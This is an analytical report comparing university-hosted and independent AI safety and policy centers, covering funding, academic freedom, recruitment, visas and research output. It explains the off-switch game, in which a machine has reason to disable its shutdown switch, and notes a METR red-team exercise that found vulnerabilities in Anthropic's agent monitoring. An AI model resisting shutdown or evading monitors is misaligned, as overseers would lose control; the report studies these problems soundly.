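The Global Priorities Institute's *History of GPI* records that the institute closed at the end of July 2025, about 15 months after FHI, but gives no reason. The closure might have resulted from funding problems, staff departures, or a decision by the university or GPI itself, so it isn't good evidence that Oxford is hostile to such centers. But it weakens the claim that FHI could have survived long term by behaving more like GPI.

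Several former FHI researchers now work at Forethought, an Oxford nonprofit unaffiliated with the university. William MacAskill, a philosopher who worked at GPI, also works there. Ough notes that Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty within four months of closing FHI. The faculty was evidently still willing to host work on AI, though with different staff and closer ties to classical philosophy.

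### GovAI after Oxford

GovAI was FHI's largest team when it left in 2021. The immediate cause was that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, offered a post to GovAI's director, Allan Dafoe. GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit* explains that Oxford told the group Dafoe could not hold both posts, and that its status as an Oxford research center depended on his appointment.

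GovAI had already considered a nonprofit because it expected "much lower administrative overhead" and more freedom to expand its activities. "Overhead" here probably refers to administrative work as much as to the percentage charge on grants. Most of its members were also at other universities, companies and think tanks by then. Sandberg gave a harsher explanation, saying that the team left to escape the faculty's bureaucratic restrictions. When GovAI relaunched, it thanked Oxford for "an excellent initial home", though it still had many friends at the university and therefore had reason to be polite.

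GovAI's departure from Oxford was at first mostly a legal change. Its office was in the same building as FHI and GPI. Ben Garfinkel, its acting director, was still a research fellow at FHI and led FHI's AI governance team. According to the announcement of the departure, the likely roles of Garfinkel and four other FHI staff needed the university's approval. Some of GovAI's early work as a nonprofit therefore came from people who still held Oxford posts.

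The relaunched group had a core team of ten, including Garfinkel and Dafoe, with one more researcher about to join. Its funders were Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Emerging Risk Research and Effective Altruism Funds. The group planned its first conference, research prizes for students and perhaps grants to others, and said its nonprofit structure gave it the flexibility to do more of this kind of work.

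By 2025 GovAI had a London office and was spending roughly £9 million a year, about two-thirds of the 2018 grant that FHI as a whole could not fully spend. If the average employee cost $150,000 to $200,000, which is a guess, GovAI's staff budget would pay for 36 to 48 people, about as many as FHI had at its peak.

The boom in AI policy may have contributed to GovAI's growth, but a group under FHI's freeze could not have grown at all. The comparison with Oxford therefore shows fairly clearly that leaving helped GovAI hire, though it does not show how good its research would have been had it stayed. Because FHI was in serious trouble, the comparison may not apply to other university centers. CSET grew faster in its first years at Georgetown than GovAI did after leaving Oxford.

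As soon as GovAI announced its plans, a reader on the EA Forum raised an objection over Dafoe's new job. Regulation could affect the share price of Alphabet, which owns DeepMind. The reader argued that if a DeepMind employee helped lead GovAI, the organization would have a severe conflict of interest in everything it did or avoided doing on regulation. The reader later withdrew a claim that Alphabet had a duty to maximize its share price, but not the main objection.

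GovAI replied that it planned a board on which no one sector (industry, government or academia) had a majority, and that people with a clear conflict of interest would recuse themselves from the relevant decisions. It also said that its policy work had mostly been cautious and had rarely judged whether there should be more regulation. This last point does not answer the objection very well, because a conflict of interest could itself make an organization cautious.

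GovAI's later decisions dealt with the conflict of interest better. The first plan was for Dafoe to be co-leader, but at the relaunch he was president and an adviser while Garfinkel led the organization, and GovAI adopted its policy of refusing donations from companies. Dafoe is not one of its four current directors. Nobody outside GovAI required these changes, whereas Oxford had prevented the original conflict by refusing the dual appointment. FHI's staff would have considered Oxford's rule bureaucracy, but it protected the center's independence from a company the center studied.

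### Who has academic freedom

FHI could be closed without anyone rejecting a paper or forbidding a topic. Bostrom and his colleagues could write what they liked while they were employed, and the faculty's reasons for ending their jobs are mostly unknown. Job protections for researchers differ sharply by type of post.

| Position | Main protection | How the job can end against the person's wishes |
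|---|---|---|
| Tenured professor at a US university | The university's contract and rules; at a public university, also the First Amendment | Dismissal for cause after a hearing, or in some cases a financial emergency or the closure of a program |
| Researcher on a fixed-term contract at a US university | The same freedom to publish if the university's rules extend it, and sometimes a union contract | The contract expires |
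| Researcher at an English university | Laws on academic freedom and employment | Dismissal or non-renewal, usually with a right to a fair reason after enough service |
| Employee of a US nonprofit | Whatever the employment contract promises | Dismissal at any time for almost any lawful reason, unless the contract says otherwise |

The usual American standard is the 1940 *Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* by the American Association of University Professors and an association of colleges. It calls for full freedom in research and publication, and for tenure after a probationary period. Because the statement is not a law, professors can enforce it only to the extent that their university has written similar promises into its contracts or rules.

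The First Amendment restrains only government, so it applies to Berkeley, a public university, but not to Georgetown, a private one. In *Demers v. Austin* (2014), the federal appeals court for the western states held that a public university professor's teaching and academic writing can have constitutional protection, even though they are part of the job. The court still weighs the professor's interest against the university's. A CSET researcher who lost a job over a report would have to rely on Georgetown's own promises instead.

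A fixed-term researcher's rights can be strong until the contract ends. Union contracts at the University of California, for instance, require just cause to dismiss a postdoctoral researcher before the appointment ends, but they do not oblige a professor to offer another one. A researcher who suspects they were not reappointed because of an unpopular paper would have to prove it, and the university can usually cite the end of a grant as the reason.

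In England, by contrast, the Education Reform Act 1988 ended traditional tenure for new appointments but protected academics' freedom to express controversial or unpopular opinions without risking their jobs. A 2023 law strengthened universities' duties on free speech, but most of it took effect in August 2025, after FHI had closed. English employment law also treats a failure to renew a fixed-term contract as a dismissal. A long-serving researcher can therefore challenge it, but a tribunal may accept an institute's closure as a fair reason.

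Staff at freestanding nonprofits have no comparable right to be judged by other scholars. The organization has broad free-speech rights against the government, but its executive and board exercise them. They can tell a researcher to drop a topic or withhold a report, and in most US states they can dismiss one who refuses. A nonprofit could write academic freedom into its employment contracts, with notice periods and an outside appeal. This would cost little, and it would let staff enforce protections that otherwise depend on the director's good practice.

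Faculty governance protects the collective judgment of the academics who take part in it, but contract researchers at a donor-funded center often have little say. At Oxford, the Faculty of Philosophy itself imposed the freeze on hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), so faculty governance did not protect the institute.

### Stanford and Harvard

Outside pressure has tested these protections at two centers that studied online misinformation, and it was much heavier than most AI centers have faced. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, founded one of them, the Stanford Internet Observatory, in 2019 with donors' money. It studied the abuse of online platforms, including false rumors about US elections. Republican members of Congress accused it of helping the government censor conservatives, which its researchers denied. A House committee subpoenaed Stanford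 in 2023, and conservative activists sued the university and some of the researchers.

Stanford paid for lawyers for its Internet Observatory, reportedly at a cost of millions of dollars, which few nonprofits of the observatory's size could have afforded. But Alex Stamos stepped down as director in late 2023, and in June 2024 news reports said that Stanford had not renewed research director Renée DiResta's contract and that other staff had to look for new jobs. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure. It said that the founding grants were running out and that work on child safety would continue under a professor.

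These explanations are compatible, since a university can defend its researchers in court and still decide not to find money for their posts. A former partner of the observatory, the Center for an Informed Public at the University of Washington, faced similar subpoenas, lawsuits and demands for records but survived. Kate Starbird, one of its founders, is a tenured professor, so the end of a grant could shrink her team without ending her job. The two centers also had different funders, which may have mattered as much as tenure.

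Joan Donovan ran a project on media manipulation at Harvard's Kennedy School, which decided in 2022 to wind it down. In December 2023, after moving to Boston University, she claimed that Harvard had pushed her out to protect its relationship with Meta, Facebook's parent company. She pointed to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's commitment to fund the Kempner Institute, which Harvard had announced in December 2021, while she was working on leaked Facebook documents.

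Harvard denied that donors had interfered. It said that Kennedy School research projects must have a faculty leader, that Donovan was a staff member, and that the school had failed to find another professor to lead the project after the original one left. It also denied firing her. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative said it had played no part in her departure.

The timing of the gift does not prove Donovan's claim. But even if Harvard's account is entirely correct, the case shows how weak a senior staff member's position can be. Donovan had a public reputation and had raised millions of dollars, yet her project could not continue without a professor willing to lead it. The same rule could affect the director of a donor-funded AI center who has no faculty post, though not a tenured founder who leads his own center, such as Russell.

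### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. The subpoenas were part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk, who had sued over its plan to restructure its business. The recipients included Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. OpenAI asked about their funding and communications on its restructuring. It also asked Encode for communications about a California AI safety bill that the group had supported.

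OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know who was behind groups that had taken Musk's side. Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, denied that Musk funded the group and said OpenAI was trying to intimidate critics. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the subpoena had made it very hard for the group to buy insurance against lawsuits over its publications.

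A university could also have been subpoenaed, as Stanford's experience shows, but it would have had its own lawyers and existing insurance. GovAI has a general counsel, which gives it part of this protection. Very small nonprofits usually have neither their own lawyers nor such insurance, and answering one demand for documents can take up much of a director's year.

The nonprofits were freer to respond publicly. Calvin described the subpoena on social media, and an OpenAI employee joined in the criticism that followed. A university center's staff could also speak out, but they might first need to agree on a position with lawyers who also had to protect the university's other dealings with the company. The nonprofits were mostly campaign groups, not research centers, so their experience is more relevant to Resolution's plan to "yell" if necessary than to ordinary technical research.

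### Federal pressure on universities

In 2025 the Trump administration began using research money as leverage against whole universities. It canceled $400 million in grants to Columbia in March, and Columbia agreed in July to pay more than $200 million to settle the government's claims. In April it froze more than $2 billion in funding for Harvard after the university rejected demands about its hiring, admissions and the views of its staff. A federal judge ruled in September that the freeze was unlawful retaliation for protected speech, and the government appealed.

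A dispute between a university and the federal government can hurt a donor-funded center on campus that did nothing to cause it. The center's professors may lose federal grants because of a protest elsewhere on campus, and administrators may discourage anything that could anger the government further. A freestanding nonprofit isn't tied to a university's disputes, but it depends on the same kind of tax exemption that President Trump threatened to take from Harvard, and it would have far less money than Harvard for a long court case.

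In the summer of 2025, the federal government suspended $584 million in research funding at the University of California's Los Angeles campus and demanded more than $1 billion to settle. Faculty associations and unions, which most nonprofit researchers do not have, sued to defend academic freedom, although the university itself did not. In November, a federal judge temporarily barred the government from using funding to coerce the university. In a separate case, researchers at the university, including some at Berkeley, had already won an order restoring many canceled grants.

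Berkeley was also under investigation over alleged antisemitism. In September 2025 it told about 160 students and employees that it had given their names to the Education Department. As a public university, it must answer requests under California's public records law, subject to exemptions, so an opponent of CHAI could ask for researchers' emails. The law does not cover Georgetown or freestanding nonprofits.

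In early 2025 the interim US attorney in Washington told Georgetown's law school that his office would not hire its students while the school taught or promoted diversity, equity and inclusion. The dean replied that the First Amendment prevented the government from dictating what the school taught. In March immigration officers detained Badar Khan Suri, an Indian postdoctoral researcher in Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, which also houses CSET. A judge ordered his release in May. Georgetown publicly supported his right to free inquiry, but neither a university nor a freestanding nonprofit can protect a foreign researcher from arrest.

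Neither CHAI nor CSET appears to have announced that it lost a project or a grant because of this pressure. Both rely heavily on private donors, which would have softened the effect. CHAI is probably more exposed, because its professors and their students also work on federally funded research, which the White House's proposed grant rules would open to political review. At CSET, self-censorship would be the more likely effect. Its researchers need officials to talk to them, and one who left a criticism out of a report to keep that access would have no reason to disclose it.

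## Recruitment of doctoral students, engineers and policy staff

Doctoral applicants want a degree and a good supervisor. Engineers tend to care more about pay and computing power, while policy analysts tend to want access to officials and a route into government. Few recruits choose an employer for its legal protections. Only a university can award the degree, but universities usually pay engineers much less than well-funded nonprofits do.

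### CHAI's doctoral students

CHAI had roughly 25 doctoral students in April 2022, according to Russell. In September 2026 CHAI's *Our People* page listed 20. Eight of the 20 started in the autumns of 2020 and 2021, but only four in the autumns of 2024 and 2025, so CHAI seems to be taking on fewer students. At least four of the 20 were CHAI interns first. BERI pays for the internships, which let both sides try working together before committing to a doctorate.

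The next table gives the latest listed jobs of 18 people who did doctoral research with CHAI. Fifteen are on the center's own list of alumni. The others are Scott Emmons, whom CHAI lists as an affiliate, and Andrea Bajcsy and Paria Rashidinejad, whom Russell named as recent graduates in 2023.

| Destination | Number | People |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty posts | 4 | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton), Andrea Bajcsy (Carnegie Mellon) |
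| AI and technology companies | 7 | Rohin Shah, Michael Dennis and Scott Emmons (Google DeepMind), Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer (OpenAI), Smitha Milli (Meta), Thanard Kurutach (Cruise) |
| AI safety nonprofits | 5 | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR.AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Lawrence Chan (METR), Daniel Filan (MATS) |
| Elsewhere | 2 | Thomas Krendl Gilbert (chief executive of Hortus AI), Paria Rashidinejad (postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley) |

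Two-thirds of them went to companies or safety nonprofits. Some of those at companies work on safety, including Shah on Google DeepMind's technical AGI safety team and Toyer on OpenAI's model safety team. A donor who wants AI companies to build safer systems would probably count those jobs as successes, but a donor who wants experts independent of the companies might not.

Four of the 18 people are professors. That is 22 percent, slightly above the 20 percent at which the number of professors would double each generation if each trained ten students. But with so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 45 percent, even if we treat them as a random sample. Sadigh, Hadfield-Menell and Fisac began their doctorates in 2012 or 2013, before CHAI existed. None of the eight people whose alumni entries show they started in 2016 or later is a professor.

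But there are already some signs of a second generation. Erdem Biyik earned his doctorate at Stanford under Sadigh, spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, where Russell and Dragan mentored him, and then became a professor at the University of Southern California. Julian Yocum, a current CHAI doctoral student, came from MIT, where Hadfield-Menell had advised him.

A count of first jobs would also put more of CHAI's graduates in academia than a count of current jobs, because Gilbert and Gates both went first to postdoctoral posts, at Cornell Tech and Stanford respectively.

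These records have several gaps. Russell's 2022 report says that six students finished their doctorates between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, and it lists Oregon State University among their destinations. But Karthika Mohan, who went there, was a postdoctoral researcher (CHAI, 2021), so the report seems to name only five new PhD graduates. Fisac started at Princeton in summer 2020 according to CHAI (2020), but in July 2021 according to Russell.

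The current list is also out of date. Chan's and Filan's entries still describe their doctorates as unfinished, and Johannes Treutlein, who started in 2022, appears as a first-year student. The list still gives Kurutach's employer as Cruise, though General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024. It may also omit anyone who left without a degree or for a job unrelated to AI.

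Thirteen of the alumni entries give both start and end dates for the doctorate, which took about five and a half years on average. This slightly strengthens the argument that AI timelines are too short to rely on new doctoral students.

Companies also recruit the supervisors. Anca Dragan, who co-advised several of CHAI's students, took a job in 2024 leading AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Replacing a supervisor halfway through a student's thesis is harder than replacing an engineer, which a university can do within months.

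### Training without a degree

Freestanding nonprofits mostly reach students through fellowships. GovAI, which ran groups in Washington and London, reports that 74 people took part in its full-time, three-month program in 2025. It received 18,000 fellowship applications that year. If all were for this program, about one in 240 succeeded. Former participants in GovAI's programs went on to work for employers including Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.

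The fellowships also help GovAI recruit its own staff. It took on 11 new research scholars and offered three former scholars more permanent jobs, while its research team grew from 11 to 17. GovAI had already seen those three work, whereas universities have to admit most doctoral students based on an application and recommendation letters.

MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers in AI safety, planned its largest program yet for summer 2026, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. It offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. MATS says that about 80 percent of its alumni work on AI safety. Most of them presumably wanted to do so before they applied, so the figure does not measure how many people the program brought into the field.

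Fellowships provide less training than their headcounts suggest. GovAI's 74 fellows received about 18 person-years of training in 2025, and 120 people at MATS for three months would receive 30. CHAI's 20 doctoral students receive 20 person-years every year. Fellowships divide the time among many people, who can find out whether they are good at the work. The smaller number of doctoral students each have long enough to attempt a problem that might take three years.

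Fellowships and nonprofit hiring still depend partly on university-trained researchers. Filan, a research manager at MATS, was one of Russell's doctoral students. Owain Evans, an MIT graduate who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, mentors researchers through MATS and a similar program, Astra.

A student can also work at a nonprofit while completing a doctorate. Chan joined METR during his doctorate at Berkeley, and Gleave started FAR.AI before finishing his. Researchers at a nonprofit can help supervise a thesis, but Berkeley requires a member of its own faculty to chair the committee that approves it. The student therefore needs a professor willing to share supervision, and the two organizations need to agree on publication.

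Nonprofits that don't offer doctorates can fund doctoral students at universities. Karim Abdel Sadek, who started at CHAI in 2025, has a fellowship from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems and people can work together. Students with such fellowships depend less on their supervisors' grants. For a nonprofit that wants trained researchers in a particular subject, funding fellowships is probably much cheaper than building an academic program.

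### Pay and computing power

A 2022 strike settlement raised the minimum pay of a half-time graduate researcher at the University of California to about $34,600 a year by October 2024. The university normally covers tuition too, and computer science departments may pay more than the minimum. The other figures in the next table are much rougher.

| Recruit | Approximate annual pay | Basis |
|---|---|---|
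| Berkeley doctoral student | $34,600 or more, plus tuition | Union minimum for a half-time post from October 2024 |
| University research engineer in an expensive US city | $100,000 to $160,000 | Rough estimate from typical university pay grades |
| Researcher at a well-funded nonprofit | $250,000 to $500,000 | Transluce's advertisement |
| Researcher at a leading AI company | Often $300,000 to $500,000 or more, plus equity | Typical advertised base salaries in 2025 |

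Transluce pays near the top of the nonprofit range, and many smaller charities pay far less. Still, the table suggests that salaries differ much more between universities and the richest nonprofits than between those nonprofits and AI companies. The companies mainly add equity, which could be worth more than the salary.

Someone who could earn $300,000 a year at a company but spends five and a half years on a doctoral stipend of $34,600 a year gives up about $1.46 million before tax. Few applicants have such an offer at 22, so most give up less, but the most capable students may receive one before they finish. AI companies now compete for beginners as well. Anthropic advertised a four-month fellowship that pays $3,850 a week, equivalent to about $200,000 a year.

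Tax filings could improve these comparisons only a little. A US charity must disclose what it pays its directors, its officers and its five best-paid other employees who earn more than $100,000, but the figures usually come out a year or more later. These disclosures can cover most of the senior staff of a small nonprofit. Georgetown files as a whole university, so a CSET analyst would almost never appear in its filing. California publishes the pay of individual University of California employees, but this excludes engineers at CHAI who are employed by BERI.

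CHAI's experience with engineers is consistent with the pay gap. Cody Wild and Steven Wang worked there as research engineers from 2018 to 2021, when Wild left for Google Research and Wang for a master's degree at ETH Zurich. A university post can give early-career engineers like these publications and references that help them get their next job.

In September 2026 CHAI listed just one research engineer, Ian Baker, who has more than two decades of experience, including at Dropbox. His stated goal is to bring industry engineering practices to academic research on AI alignment. His example suggests that universities can attract some experienced engineers who care about the work, but a center that needs ten is unlikely to find that many willing to take a large pay cut.

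Access to computing power depends less on the host. A university center and a nonprofit can both rent computing power or buy servers, and researchers at either can apply to the National AI Research Resource pilot, a US government program that provides computing time. Neither can match a leading AI company's computing power or its researchers' access to unreleased models. A center can still appeal to engineers by giving each person a generous computing budget and letting them publish what they find.

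### CSET's analysts and the route into government

CSET recruited for a different mix of skills. In its annual report for 2025, Toner described a team that combined data skills, foreign languages, national security experience and technical expertise. William Hannas, the former CIA analyst on the founding team, was still at CSET in 2025.

CSET wanted this mix of staff for projects like one that year, in which its researchers examined nearly 3,000 contract awards to see how China's military buys AI from commercial companies. Such a project needs people who read Chinese, people who can organize the data, and people who know what an army would want the equipment for. A computer science department rarely employs all three. A freestanding think tank could hire the same team, but Georgetown already taught security and languages and had students who could work as research assistants.

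The job titles in CSET's report range from research analyst to senior fellow, much like those at an independent think tank. Staff can advance through these positions without a doctorate or a faculty appointment. University employment may also include discounted tuition, which helps analysts who want a further degree.

Early in the Biden administration, Matheny, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan went from CSET to White House posts on technology. There appears to be no public count of how many other CSET staff entered government, so we can't calculate a rate or compare it with GovAI's. CSET also can't be credited with all four careers, because Matheny had already run a government agency and Chhabra had already worked at the White House.

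Khan, who joined the National Security Council after working as a CSET research fellow, is a better example of the career a younger analyst might hope for. Former officials on the staff can explain how a government office works and recommend people to old colleagues. CSET added to those connections in October 2025 with a six-member advisory board that included Alan Estevez, a former under secretary of commerce.

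A freestanding nonprofit can provide the same route. Remco Zwetsloot, another former CSET researcher, leads the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows with technical knowledge in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks without requiring them to work for a university first.

The law gives universities a modest advantage in lending staff to the federal government. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a federal agency can borrow a university employee for up to two years and then extend the arrangement to four, while the employee keeps the university job. A nonprofit can also lend staff, but a federal agency must first certify that the organization is eligible, which depends on whether one of its main functions is to provide research, advice or similar services to governments or universities. A policy center has a reasonable chance of qualifying, but a laboratory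 that only studies neural networks may not.

### Visas

At least six of CHAI's 20 listed doctoral students earned all their earlier degrees abroad. A foreign student can enter the United States on an F-1 visa, which has no annual limit but requires admission to a government-certified school. A research nonprofit cannot sponsor an F-1 visa, so it cannot use this route to recruit people from abroad who are new to research.

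A freestanding nonprofit center can hire international students on F-1 visas after they graduate. These graduates may work in their field for 12 months, and those with science or engineering degrees can usually get another 24 months if the employer meets certain conditions. To work there before graduating, students generally need their university's authorization, which may require the job to be part of their studies.

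Most skilled foreign workers need an H-1B visa for longer employment. Congress limits new H-1B visas to 85,000 a year, and the government holds a lottery because employers want many more. Since early 2026 the lottery has favored higher-paid jobs. AI companies have to enter it, but universities, nonprofit research organizations and nonprofits with a suitable affiliation to a university do not.

FAR.AI or METR could have the same exemption from the H-1B lottery as Berkeley, but a nonprofit has to prove that it qualifies. Since January 2025, research has only needed to be a "fundamental activity" of the organization, even if it isn't the main one. A group that mostly campaigns for laws would find this harder to show. An employer without its own exemption can still avoid the lottery for someone who spends at least half their time at a university on work that serves the university's purposes.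 That could cover an engineer whom BERI places at CHAI.

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for most new H-1B petitions for workers outside the country. The order was to last a year unless he extended it and had no general exception for universities or research nonprofits. The payment would exceed the annual salary of most postdoctoral researchers. The government later said the payment generally did not apply to people changing status inside the United States, which made foreign students who had already graduated there much cheaper to hire than equally good researchers abroad.

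Universities have smaller advantages in other visa and green card categories. Most research universities can sponsor visiting scholars on J-1 exchange visas, while a small nonprofit usually needs another organization to do it. Universities can also sponsor outstanding researchers for one type of green card, but a private employer can do so only if it has at least three full-time researchers and a record of achievement in the field.

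A freestanding organization can also hire people in another country, as GovAI does in London. Berkeley could in principle open an office abroad, but the director of one of its centers could not make that decision alone.

### Studies of university research centers

Barry Bozeman, Craig Boardman, Branco Ponomariov and their colleagues have studied university research centers for more than two decades. Many of the centers they examined were federally funded science and engineering centers with industry partners.

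Bozeman and Elizabeth Corley (2004), in *Scientists' Collaboration Strategies*, studied 451 scientists and engineers at US academic research centers. Most worked mainly with people in their immediate group, though those with large grants tended to collaborate more widely. So bringing people into one center doesn't guarantee that they will work with colleagues from other fields.

Collaboration did not clearly make them more productive either. *The Impact of Research Collaboration on Scientific Productivity* (Sooho Lee and Bozeman, 2005) used the résumés and survey answers of 443 scientists at such centers. Those with more collaborators published more papers, but when the researchers divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors, the number of collaborators no longer predicted output.

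Both studies covered only people who already belonged to centers, so they cannot show what joining one does. *Influencing Scientists' Collaboration and Productivity Patterns through New Institutions* (Ponomariov and Boardman, 2010) came closer by tracking the publications of scientists at one large center over their careers. Affiliation was associated with more publications and more co-authors from other disciplines, other institutions and industry. However, the center may have recruited people whose careers were already taking off, and some of the extra papers may reflect the extra co-authors.

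The most relevant work on students is *Academic Faculty in University Research Centers* (Bozeman and Boardman, 2013), which found that professors in centers worked more with industry than professors outside them, without withdrawing from teaching and supporting students. *Role Strain in University Research Centers* (Boardman and Bozeman, 2007) used interviews to examine how the demands of a center can compete with those of a professor's department. A young professor at CHAI could face that problem because the department, not the center, starts the case for tenure.

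These findings apply fairly well to CHAI, where the senior researchers are professors who also belong to university departments. They apply much less to CSET, whose analysts mostly work for the center full time, and they provide no direct evidence about freestanding nonprofits, which the studies did not include.

It is unclear whether CHAI changed its students' careers, because many of Berkeley's other AI graduates also go to Google, OpenAI and leading universities. A better test would compare CHAI's students with others who entered the same department in the same years with similar interests, and count how many in each group still worked on AI safety five years after graduating.

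## Research output and standing with machine-learning researchers

CHAI's research may be better evidence than its graduates' careers of what the center added. One of its best-known early results is about whether a robot would let a person switch it off.

### The off-switch game

Even without a survival instinct, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a design that would remove this reason.

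Their model is a simple assistance game, in which the robot's goal is to do what is good for the person, but it is uncertain what that is. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person, who knows *U*, which may be negative. The robot can bypass its off switch and act at once, which produces *U*, switch itself off, which produces 0, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or switch it off.

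Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10. A rational person would stop the action only if it were harmful.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 10 | 0 | 6 |

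Waiting is best because the person's decision gives the robot information it lacks. In general, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

Δ = min { P(*U* > 0) × E[*U* | *U* > 0], P(*U* < 0) × E[−*U* | *U* < 0] },

where P is a probability and E an average, both according to the robot's beliefs. The first term is the benefit the robot would expect to lose by switching itself off. The second is the harm it would expect to do by acting at once. In the example they are 6 and 4, so waiting is better by 4. With a rational person, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

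A robot that is certain an action is good gains nothing by waiting. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot does better by ignoring the off switch. That can be the right design. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

In the numerical example, if the person chose wrongly at a fixed rate, the robot would still wait as long as that rate was below 40 percent, the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is harmful. A robot that was 95 percent sure its action was harmless would wait only if the person was wrong less than 5 percent of the time. (The paper uses a more realistic model, in which people make mistakes mostly when little is at stake.) The result therefore depends on keeping a capable machine suitably unsure of what people want, and the game includes no method for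 doing that.

CHAI's result built on work at a freestanding nonprofit. Nate Soares and colleagues, most of them at MIRI, had introduced the shutdown problem in 2015. They tried to adjust a robot's goals so that it would accept being switched off, but at best they could make it indifferent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot a positive incentive to accept it by having the robot treat the person's decision as evidence.

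Others extended the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) grew out of a workshop in MIRIx, MIRI's program for local study groups. It allowed for any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and proved that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the players cannot see everything relevant. If the robot knows something the person doesn't, even a rational person may stop a helpful action, so the robot may again have reason to avoid the switch.

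The first paper appeared in November 2016, three months after CHAI's founding grant, so its authors probably did much of the work before they could spend the new money. All four were at Berkeley, though Abbeel was also at OpenAI, and they might well have written it without a center.

### Counts of papers and citations

There appears to be no public total for CHAI's papers or citations. The nearest recent count covers Berkeley as a whole. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) studied papers on generative AI published by five companies and six universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

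The universities published more papers, but the companies' papers received more citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the six universities. For generative AI research in general, Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. By this count, the universities had 3,578 papers with 78,858 citations, or about 22 each, and the companies had 1,527 papers with 119,845 citations, or about 78 each. The popularity of the companies' models probably explains some of this gap, since researchers who use a model usually cite the paper that introduced it.

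None of the 11 institutions is a freestanding nonprofit, so the count can't be used to compare university-hosted centers with freestanding ones. It would also miss much of CHAI's theoretical work, because Strauss and colleagues selected papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". The abstract of *The Off-Switch Game* contains none of their search terms, so they would have left the paper out even if it had appeared in 2020.

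They also had to collect papers from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, because their main database omitted work published only there and contained nothing from Anthropic. A fair count of METR's or Redwood's output would need the same step.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 69,290 papers accepted at ten major venues from 2020 to 2025 but sorts them by venue and year, not by institution. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) added papers from particular authors and organizations, including CHAI, FAR.AI, GovAI, METR, MIRI and Redwood, to an existing collection on AI safety. This method finds more of the nonprofits' work, but the total for each group depends on which organizations the researchers thought to include.

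Even a complete list of conference papers would omit much of the centers' research, including CSET's reports on Chinese military purchasing and many of METR's evaluations. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could use those findings immediately, but other researchers may never cite them.

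Some of the work remains private. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which confidential information could go into the public version. Citation counts don't include the private reports, though they may have influenced the companies more than the public one did.

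### MIRI and METR

MIRI has published little in machine-learning venues. Most of its technical work was mathematical and appeared as technical reports, preprints and workshop papers. In 2018 it decided to keep new research private by default, and in 2020 it said the main research it had begun in 2017 had made too little progress. It has since focused on warning the public and governments about advanced AI.

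MIRI had some standing among machine-learning researchers. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI, partly because a well-regarded machine-learning researcher had reviewed its paper on logical induction very favorably. Logical induction is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The off-switch game also shows that MIRI's questions could reach leading AI researchers even when its own papers didn't appear at their conferences.

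METR's best-known work is a measure it introduced in March 2025, the time horizon. METR gives skilled people a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50 percent chance of success. A horizon of one hour means the model completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. It does not mean the model works for an hour or could replace someone for an hour in an ordinary job. METR found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

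AI companies and forecasters soon began to use the measure. OpenAI listed METR's time-horizon evaluation among the outside tests of GPT-5. When METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports, it drew on its own earlier estimates for three Claude models. This is good evidence that developers take METR seriously, though it doesn't prove the measure is right. The tasks are tidier than most real work, and the estimates become unreliable once the best models can do nearly all the tasks.

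A university laboratory could have invented the time horizon metric but would find it harder to keep current, because someone has to test each important new model and keep writing longer tasks. A doctoral student would get little credit for testing the fifteenth model, whereas METR can pay people to do this work as their job.

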